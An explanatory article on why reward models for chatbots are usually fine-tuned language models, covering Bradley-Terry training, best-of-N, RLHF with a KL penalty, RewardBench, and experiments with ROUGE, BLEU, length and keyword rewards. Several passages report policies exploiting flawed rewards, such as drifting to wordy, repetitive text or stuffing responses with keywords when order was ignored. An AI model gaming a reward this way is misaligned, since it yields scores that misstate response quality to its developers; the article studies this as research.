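# Why reward models are usually fine-tuned large language models, and what semantic understanding this supplies

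## What a reward model is and how it is trained, used and tested

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how well the response answers the prompt. Chatbot developers use these scores to pick the best of several responses and to train the model that writes them. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that nothing in this definition refers to a language model, so it makes no difference who or what wrote the response. Most reward models are nevertheless large language models that developers have retrained to output a score instead of text. The usual explanation is that a useful score depends on what the prompt and response mean, and a language model can already represent much of that meaning. Whether the score reflects this understanding is a separate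 question that experiments can address.

### Prompts, responses and preference pairs

Suppose someone gives a chatbot the prompt "How long should I boil an egg if I want a runny yolk?" Response A is "Lower it into boiling water, leave it for six minutes, then cool it under the tap." Response B is the same except that it says "twelve" instead of "six", which gives a hard yolk. Almost anyone who has cooked an egg would choose A. A preference pair consists of the prompt and both responses, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. A reward model learns from pairs like this.

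The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. It is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model tends to continue text rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar.

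Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The first round is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on example prompts with good responses. But somebody has to write those responses, and there is no single right answer for qualities such as tone or politeness. Comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book.

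Responses in real pairs differ in more ways than those in the egg example. The survey gives a pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgments on chatbot responses. The user asks who the South African president is. The rejected response is only "Jacob Zuma", while the chosen one names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The chosen response is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label records only which response was preferred. A reward model has to learn from many such pairs which differences mattered.

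Labelers, the people who make these choices, also disagree with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labelers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time. These labelers had passed a screening test. A training method for reward models therefore has to account for the probability that a labeler will prefer one response to another.

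### From pairs to scores

The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons. It works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that a labeler prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

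The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to values close to 1, and large negative numbers to values close to 0.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that this formula gives the labelers' actual choices a high probability. The quantity to bring down, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset, is the loss:

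loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The function σ turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82 that a labeler prefers A. The loss on this pair is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, if the labeler chose A, and about 1.70 if the labeler chose B. Equal scores would give a loss of about 0.69 for either choice. The correction to the parameters is proportional to the probability that the formula gave to the choice the labeler did not make, which is 0.18 if the labeler chose A and 0.82 if the labeler chose B. Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order therefore change the parameters most, and pairs that it already separates widely in the right order hardly change them.

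Labelers often rank more than two responses to a prompt. For InstructGPT they ranked four to nine, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit (fit the training examples at the expense of new ones) after a single pass, because each response appears in several pairs. They instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step.

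Adding 3 to both scores gives A 5.0 and B 3.5, but the difference is still 1.5, the probability 0.82 and the loss 0.20. No amount of preference data can distinguish the two sets of scores. The shift can also differ between prompts, say 3 for the egg question and −10 for a request for a poem, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities.

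Training determines only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. A score of 5.0 on the egg question and 2.0 on the poem does not necessarily mean that the egg answer is better. Developers often shift all the scores by the same amount afterwards to bring them to a convenient level (Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of their labelers' own demonstrations to zero), but this does not remove offsets that may differ between prompts.

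In practice, the scores seem less arbitrary than the mathematics allows. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used a linear model to predict the average score that a given policy would earn on a prompt, from only a numerical summary of the prompt. For one reward model and five policies, the predictions accounted for between 46% and 59% of the variation on new prompts. This would have been much harder if the constants had varied randomly from prompt to prompt. They speculate that one reason is that preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may push a fine-tuned language model towards a single scale for all prompts.

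The Bradley-Terry rule applies equally to data that contains no text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They trained reward models from scratch for Atari games and simulated robots, using networks as small as two layers of 64 units. A reward model therefore does not have to start from a language model, but developers choose to start from one when they want to score text.

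### What the scores are for

Lambert sums up an ordinary reward model's job with the question "How good is this whole answer?" (Other kinds score each step of a chain of reasoning, or estimate at each token whether the final answer will be correct.) The score has two main uses.

The simpler one is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With the egg question and N = 2, that would be response A. The policy needs no further training, and since all N responses answer the same prompt, the free constant doesn't affect which one scores highest. A larger N raises the chance that at least one response is very good, but also the chance that one gets a high score by mistake. Liu and colleagues warn that with a flawed reward model, picking the top score can make matters worse.

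Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy. InstructGPT shows the usual order of the stages. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 13,000 prompts with example responses, then trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The last stage, reinforcement learning, needed only about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. In this stage, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that responses with high scores become more likely.

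Left to itself, this last stage tends to go wrong. A reward model has learned from the kind of response that the policy wrote at the start, and its scores are less trustworthy for anything very different. A policy that drifts far enough can find responses with high scores that people do not like; Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and overly wordy text. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting, and train the policy to maximise the average of

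r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference policy, normally the model as it stood after SFT. β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, a response that is a thousand times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses about 0.35 from its score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so papers call the penalty a KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied, when training might otherwise reduce them to a single high-scoring answer. The free constant drops out here too, because adding the same amount to the score of every possible response to a prompt doesn't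 change which policy is best.

RLHF is no longer the only reinforcement learning used to train language models. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer or runs the code. Lambert lists this as one of three stages in current practice, along with SFT and training on preferences. Such checks are less noisy than human preferences but apply to far fewer tasks. No program can verify that an answer is tactful or helpful, and Liu and colleagues conclude that checkable rewards complement RLHF rather than replace it.

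### How researchers grade reward models

The obvious way to test a reward model is to set aside some human preference pairs before training and count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement between labelers limits accuracy on the older test sets to somewhere between 60% and 70%, so even an excellent reward model looks mediocre on them.

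RewardBench consists mostly of pairs of responses in which one is better for a verifiable reason, such as the other having a bug in its code or a wrong fact. The reward model scores each response separately, and the pair counts as a win if the better response gets the higher score. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 2.0 and 0.5 count the same as scores of 0.51 and 0.50. Random guessing would win 50% of the pairs on average.

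The Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning sections contain 2,985 pairs in total. Some rejected responses in Chat Hard look good but answer a slightly different question. In Safety, the better response refuses a dangerous request but helps with a harmless one that contains alarming words. Reasoning covers mathematics and code. A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets. It has half the weight of each other section in the final average, partly because it is noisy.

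*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The egg question, for example, might come with response A, a response that recommends twelve minutes, one that recommends one minute and one that explains how to poach an egg. The 1,865 prompts cover six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

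| Domain | Prompts | What sets the correct response apart |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It is free of the factual errors, often subtle, in the others |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the request warrants |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question in the prompt and not a related one |
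| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct, and each should outscore every wrong one |

The Ties domain works differently from the others. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should give red and green similar scores. The result for this domain depends partly on whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

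The final score is an unweighted average over the six domains, so one prompt in Precise Instruction Following counts about three times as much as one in Focus. Scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. A reward model that ranks the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would score 90% on pairs, but between 70% and 90% when the correct response must beat three wrong ones at once, depending on how much its mistakes fall on the same prompts. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one.

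They also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on a range of standard tests, and the results correlated strongly with the benchmark scores (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. In 17 training runs, very poor reward models produced worse policies, but among reward models built from the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts, those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced policies of roughly equal quality.

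## The argument that a useful score depends on meaning

Papers usually explain in no more than a sentence or two why reward models should be built from language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start from a language model "since the reward model needs to understand language". *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) gives much the same reason and concludes that reward models always need a pretrained model as their base.

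Hasanaliyev and colleagues make this argument in two sentences. They write that a useful score is a complex function of the prompt and the response, "requiring semantic understanding of the prompt and the appropriateness of the response". Developers therefore usually fine-tune large language models, which "bake in the requisite semantic understanding". For support they cite a review, not an experiment. They also explain that developers learn a score because people care about many qualities in a response, and it would be onerous to define each one in advance, especially one as vague as helpfulness.

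### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument rests on four claims:

- A useful score depends on the prompt and the response together. "Six minutes" is a fine answer to one question and nonsense as an answer to another.
- Whether a response suits a prompt depends on what the two texts mean, and much less on which words they use.
- Preference data are too scarce to teach a model a language from nothing.
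- Pretrained language models already represent much of the meaning.

The argument depends on the claim about scarce data, which Hasanaliyev and colleagues do not state. If a network could learn English from 30,000 comparisons, developers could skip pretraining and start from random parameters, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari games.

A useful score depends on both texts almost by definition. That it depends on meaning is also partly a matter of definition, since a false answer is bad however well it is worded. But reward models learn from labelers' choices, and how closely those choices follow meaning is an empirical question. The claims about scarce data and pretrained models are entirely empirical.

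In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model from OpenAI, to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, using a reward model built from the same network. When the training used only 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's at least 86% of the time. Using four times as many comparisons made almost no difference. This is what we would expect if the network had already learned English and the labels only had to indicate which style people wanted. Summarization was harder, and they collected 60,000 labels for it.

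Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They trained several networks to predict human ratings from a news article and its summary, using ratings for just 2,500 summaries of 500 articles. One version used BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, to turn each text into a vector. BERT's parameters stayed frozen, and only a small network on top learned from the ratings. This version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.32 and 0.35 for two versions that built their vectors from pretrained vectors for single words.

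These baselines also had some pretraining, so the experiment shows the value of representing words in context rather than the value of pretraining itself. BERT's advantage depended on how the scorer used the vectors. When Böhm and colleagues computed the score from similarities between sentences instead, BERT did slightly worse than the simpler encoders.

### Two tests of semantic understanding

"Semantic understanding" can mean a great deal. For the purpose of judging a score, two tests are enough:

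- **Sensitivity:** the score changes when the meaning changes in a way that matters.
- **Invariance:** the score stays put when only the wording changes.

The prompt determines which features of a response should affect its score. If a user asks for an answer without the letter u, word choice is part of the task, so a good score should depend on it.

Suppose the prompt is "Can I put a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher?" and the reference answer is "No, you should not put a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher." A crude word-overlap score is the share of a response's words that also appear in the reference.

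| Response | Is it a good answer? | Words also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you should put a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher." | No, it reverses the advice | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| "Never machine-wash that kind of skillet." | Yes, it paraphrases the reference | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| "No, you should not put a cast-iron pan in the microwave." | No, it answers another question | 10 of 11 (91%) |

The overlap score fails both tests. A response loses only ten points for advice that would ruin the pan, but loses all its points for a harmless change of wording. Comparing the responses with the prompt instead of the reference doesn't help. Seven of the ten words in the reversed answer occur in the prompt, compared with seven of the eleven in the reference answer, so the wrong answer scores higher.

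A trained reward model can pass a sensitivity test of this kind. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on labelers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then swapped the roles of the people in good summaries, which changes who did what to whom but hardly changes the words. Their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original higher about 97% of the time. It also scored extracts from the post higher with the sentences in their proper order than shuffled about three-quarters of the time, although shuffling barely changes word-overlap scores.

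### Rewarding overlap with a reference

If the argument is right, scores that don't depend on meaning should make poor rewards. The classic example is ROUGE, a family of measures researchers have long used to grade summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a human-written reference, ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words found in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

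Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models by best-of-N sampling, with N up to 2,048, and asked people whether the selected summary was better than the reference. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller N than selecting by any of the reward models, and the best summaries it found were clearly worse. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from an SFT model. On pairs from a policy already trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models still reached 62%. Word overlap is apparently of little use for picking the best summary once all the candidates are decent.

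Böhm and colleagues made the same comparison using reinforcement learning. They trained one summarizer on ROUGE-L and another on their BERT-based reward, and three people rated both summaries of 20 articles. The ROUGE-trained system got higher ROUGE scores, as expected, but people rated the BERT-trained system's summary higher for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-trained system's higher for 15%.

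### Rewarding length and other simple features

Length is a still cruder reward, because it ignores the prompt and every word in the response. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried it with the formula

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length, for example 156 tokens. A response of exactly 156 tokens earns 1, one of 78 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 312 tokens earns 0. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three datasets, once with this formula and once with an ordinary learned reward model. Simulated judges built from OpenAI models then compared the results with the SFT model's responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

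| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length reward | Length reward, no KL penalty | Longest of 8 SFT responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 58 | 56 | 53 | 48 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 58 | 59 | 58 | 57 |
| RLCD (conversation) | 63 | 64 | 51 | 52 |

A reward based only on length, with no access to meaning, matched the learned reward models. This counts against the argument, but only to a degree. The simulated judges may themselves favor long responses, as Singhal and colleagues warn. The result also reflects badly on the reward models of 2023, whose own scores tracked length closely. And on two of the three datasets, the length reward did little without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out padding and repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, the meaningful content came from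 the policy, and the reward only encouraged length.

The gains from rewarding length also don't last. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained policies for up to 5,000 steps, whereas Singhal and colleagues had stopped at 400 or fewer. Kim and Seo used a strong reward model with 34 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment. When length was the only reward, the scores from this model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the responses kept getting longer.

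Kim and Seo then added hand-made features one at a time, multiplying them together. A repetition penalty, the share of three-word sequences that occur only once, slowed the decline, and adding relevance to the prompt reversed it. On one of their two datasets, the rank correlation between the hand-made reward and the strong reward model's score over the course of training was −0.66 with length alone, 0.05 with the repetition penalty added, and 0.86 with relevance added as well. Relevance alone did not work either.

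Their final version multiplies length, non-repetition and relevance for open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression. For questions with a definite answer, it drops length and rewards similarity to a reference answer. This raised the correlation to 0.99. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares responses, the policy's win rate rose from 15.9% after SFT to 23.4%. A policy trained with length alone reached 16.9%, and policies trained with two large reward models reached 28.0% and 29.1%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the policy scored slightly above both of the policies trained with those models.

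Meaning enters the formulas through their inputs, although none of the formulas looks like language understanding. The relevance score comes from Contriever, a pretrained network that search systems use to match questions with passages. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two kinds, and the reference answers came with the dataset. When Kim and Seo assigned the questions to the two kinds at random, the policy got worse, and its score on a collection of standard language tasks dropped from 34.9 to 28.4. With length as the only reward, that score was 7.4.

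The hand-made reward also worked much less well for judging responses than for training. It picked the better response in 59.5% of RewardBench pairs, while the 34-billion-parameter reward model did so in 85.1%. A reward based on length alone scored 32% on the Chat Hard section, well below chance.

### Why BLEU works better than it should

The most awkward result for the argument comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. BLEU is an overlap measure from machine translation. It takes the shares p₁ to p₄ of a response's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in a reference, and combines them as

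BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ ln pₙ),

where the weights wₙ are normally ¼ each. BP is a penalty for short responses. It equals 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, for a reference of r words and a response of c words. A response half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score.

Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two chatbots, and had various language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time. A strong reward model with 8 billion parameters matched them 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer response matched them 65.1% of the time.

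BLEU also worked as a reward. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 prompts with either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and got nearly the same results. When two of the paper's coauthors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which was which, they judged the BLEU-trained policy's response at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* with different prompts and a newer reward model, and BLEU fell further behind. The table shows average benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B. The two columns use different benchmarks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

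| Training | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 31.6 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 37.3 |
| SFT on reference answers | 40.0 | 36.3 |

BLEU produced about 89% of the reward model's improvement in one study and 78% in the other. Random rewards produced almost no improvement, so the gains came from the content of the reward. BLEU's success needs explaining, because it would favor an answer that recommends putting cast iron in the dishwasher.

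One of the paper's examples suggests an answer. A user asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference has a heading for each language and gives 6.1 billion. One response also gives 6.1 billion in both languages, while the other gives a wrong figure of 6.955 billion. BLEU gives the correct response 0.18 and the wrong one 0.10. The BLEU formula contains no information about population or Ukrainian. A language model wrote the reference with the question as input and supplied the correct figure, and BLEU only measured how closely each response matched that reference. Real responses also rarely differ by a single decisive word, as the cast-iron answers do. A response based on a misreading of the question usually differs from a good reference in many places, which a measure of overlap can detect.

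BLEU becomes a worse judge when its reference is worse, as we would expect if the reference supplies the meaning. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, two of the strongest models then available, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time. With the same formula but a reference from a Qwen model of only half a billion parameters, agreement was 60.9%, lower than for always choosing the longer response. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can look quite different, as expected from the invariance test.

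The quality of the references may also explain why overlap failed in a very similar experiment. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used ROUGE-L to train an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Its average rating from GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.59 to 3.37. The references were mostly Reddit answers, output from an older OpenAI model and web documents. Plain SFT on them instead lowered the rating to 2.59, so judging by GPT-4's ratings, the model already wrote better answers than its references.

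Yet Li and colleagues got good results from the same references with a different scorer. PrefBERT is a pretrained encoder with 150 million parameters, fine-tuned on 19,000 human and AI ratings to grade a response against a reference. Policies trained on its scores reached 3.98, about the same as the 3.99 achieved with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model. A scorer that could represent meaning was able to use mediocre references that were useless for word matching.

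### Answers that a program can check

Jiang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 mathematics problems with an answer-checking program in place of a reward model, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 46.1 to 51.9. (Not all of such a gain need come from the checking. In another of their experiments with this model, random rewards raised the score on one mathematics test by almost six points, as much as a reward model did.)

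Such a program passes both tests within its narrow range. It can treat 0.5 and ½ as the same answer, and 0.5 and 0.05 as different ones. It doesn't have to interpret the problem, because whoever supplied the correct answer has already done that. Similarly, whoever writes software tests has to understand a request in words to turn it into conditions that a computer can check mechanically.

Jiang and colleagues tried to extend this to open-ended prompts, which have no single final answer. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, uses a reference answer to list the points that any good response must cover. It picks out the keywords that express those points, which make up about 15% of the reference answer, and writes short programs to check style, such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary code checks that the keywords appear in the right order and runs the style programs.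 No neural network scores the responses, yet the method beat the reward model, by 39.8 to 37.3 with the 7-billion-parameter policy.

Keyword matching beat the reward model only when a language model chose the keywords. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, the method scored 31.1 and the reward model 28.8. When Jiang and colleagues picked the same share of words at random, the score fell to 27.0, and when they picked words by a standard statistic of how distinctive each one is, it was 27.4. The code that counts the keywords is also easy to exploit. When it ignored their order, the policy learned to write very long responses that mentioned as many keywords as possible, and the score fell to 17.8.

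### Where the meaning has to enter

A score can also draw on meaning through a sentence embedding model, a network that turns texts into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a reward based on the cosine similarity s between the vectors of the response and a reference. The reward is 0 up to a threshold τ and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) above it, so with τ = 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5. This reward is meant to treat paraphrases as equally valid, which BLEU does not do.

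Similar vectors do not guarantee a useful score, however. In the study by Böhm and colleagues, the cosine similarity between BERT's vectors for a summary and its reference had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings, the same as BLEU. The small network trained on BERT's vectors reached 0.51 without using a reference. The scorer had to represent meaning and also learn from people which differences in meaning they cared about.

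ROUGE, BLEU, keyword matching, PrefBERT and answer checking all need a reference or a correct answer for every prompt. Providing these is practical for a fixed set of training prompts. It makes little sense for best-of-N sampling on a question a user has just typed, because a model good enough to write the reference could answer the user directly. In that setting, the scorer has only the prompt and the response, and must determine from them what the user is asking and whether the response answers it.

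The argument is strongest in this setting, but it still does not fully justify the usual practice. Böhm and colleagues' scorer also received only the source text and the summary, and it was a frozen encoder, small by current standards, with one hidden layer on top. The need for meaning explains why a scorer should start from a pretrained representation of language, but not why that representation should come from a large model built to generate text, or why developers should fine-tune it.

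## How a language model is turned into a scorer

A language model needs only a small change to produce scores. At every token, it computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents the text so far. Its output layer uses this vector to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with one that produces a single number and keep the rest of the network.

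### From two texts to one vector

Developers first join the prompt and the response into one text with a fixed format. For their Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues used the forum's name, the title, the post, "TL;DR:" and the summary, in that order. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one.

The vectors pass through the layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at each token with information from the tokens before it. In the egg example, the vector at "six" can include information from "runny yolk" in the prompt, but not from the advice to cool the egg, which comes later. Only the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole prompt and response, so reward models usually compute the score from it.

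Attention lets one vector summarize the text, but doesn't guarantee a good summary. Pretraining helps because the model has to predict each next token from a single hidden state, and that prediction often depends on much of the preceding text. Whether the text was a good answer matters less for prediction, but training on preference pairs can change what the last hidden state represents.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that reward models did better when every text ended with the same special token and the score came from the hidden state at that token. They suggest two reasons. The first is that a few final words can reverse the meaning of a text. For example, "You can put a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher" is bad advice, but adding "if you want it to rust" turns it into a warning. The second is that without an end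 marker, the model has to produce a sensible score at every token where the text might stop. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* describes a more general design, which pools the hidden states into one vector and scores that vector.

### From one vector to one number

The output layer of a language model is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden state gives that token's score, and a further formula turns all the scores into probabilities. The reward head that replaces this layer has only one row, w:

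r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of prompt x and response y, and d is the number of values in it. Suppose d were 3 and w were (0.5, −1, 2). If response A to the egg question gave the hidden state (2, 1, 1), its score would be 1 − 1 + 2 = 2.0. If response B gave (2, 1, 0.25), its score would be 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

These two hidden states differ only in their third value, which has a large weight. If they were identical, no choice of w could give the good answer a higher score than the bad one. This kind of head can score two answers differently only if the backbone, the language model underneath, already represents them differently.

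The weights in w start as random numbers, so the first scores are meaningless. For each preference pair, the same network scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry loss determines how to adjust w and, usually, the backbone's parameters. The random start can affect the result. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

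### Few new weights and few labels

In a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, very little of the network is new. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8B model hidden states of 4,096 values, and a configuration file on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The output layer therefore has 4,096 × 128,256 = 525,336,576 weights, while the reward head that replaces it has 4,096. The other 7.5 billion parameters stay in place, so the head makes up about one parameter in 1.8 million.

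The preference data are also much smaller than the pretraining data. Stiennon and colleagues had 64,832 comparisons, each with a post of at most 512 tokens and two summaries of at most 48 tokens each, for a total of at most 40 million tokens. Their language models were pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens, at least 5,000 times as many.

Both numbers have grown since. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on one of the largest open preference datasets, with about 700,000 pairs. They cut each text off at 4,096 tokens, so the pairs held at most 5.7 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025), more than 2,600 times as many.

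The number of tokens in the preference data overstates how much a model can learn from them, because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the labels and doesn't train the model to predict the text of the responses. Each label records which of two responses was better, which is at most one bit of information. So 700,000 labels carry at most 88 kilobytes, much less than the text of a novel. That is too little to teach a network English, how to cook eggs and South African politics. Nearly all such knowledge has to come from pretraining.

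This supports the claim that preference data are too scarce to teach a model language, but it does not show that pretrained knowledge affects the score. Stiennon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that it does. They trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. Larger models learn more in pretraining, but they may also learn more from the same labels.

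### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues used this design in 2019, putting a randomly initialized head on top of GPT-2. GPT-2's hidden states had 1,280 values, so the head was even smaller. The team followed Radford and colleagues, who had fine-tuned a pretrained language model for other language tasks in 2018.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model. This would have saved computation, and they hoped it would help the reward model keep up with the policy. It failed because the reward model had at most 60,000 labeled examples, while reinforcement learning used 2 million responses. Training on the labels enough times to keep the scores accurate would have made the reward model overfit. So they trained two separate copies of the same language model. When labelers kept judging new responses during reinforcement learning, they retrained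 the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model with a new random head.

Stiennon and colleagues moved to GPT-3-style models with up to 6.7 billion parameters for their main experiments. Their reward model was the same size as the policy and started from the SFT model, which had already learned to write summaries.

To get around the shortage of labels, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called preference model pretraining, which used millions of pairs from public websites. On Reddit, the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one, which gave 1.1 million pairs. From Wikipedia, they took 1.4 million passages from before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism. Most of the rest came from question-and-answer pages on Stack Exchange. These pairs required no labeling work, though upvotes are a rough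 guide to quality.

They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets for seven tasks, including the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. With only 500 pairs, the extra stage significantly raised the average accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. This fits the idea that training on general text judgments can partly replace task-specific labels, at least in large enough models.

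Practising by directly ranking two comments worked less well than a simpler exercise, in which the model had to prefer the better comment with the label "GOOD" over the same comment with the label "BAD", and the reverse for the worse comment. Models trained on the simpler exercise were 5 percentage points more accurate after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points more after 5,000. Askell and colleagues think that a detailed ranking by upvotes is partly wrong for the next task, so the model has to unlearn it.

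The extra stage also needed a second loss. Models trained on the preference loss alone during this stage did well with very few fine-tuning pairs but eventually fell behind models that had skipped the stage. Adding the ordinary next-token loss on the better text of each pair solved this. Next-token training alone was about as good as skipping the stage, so the benefit came from combining the two losses. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss by itself favors trivial features such as text length, and that predicting text keeps the model using richer features of language.

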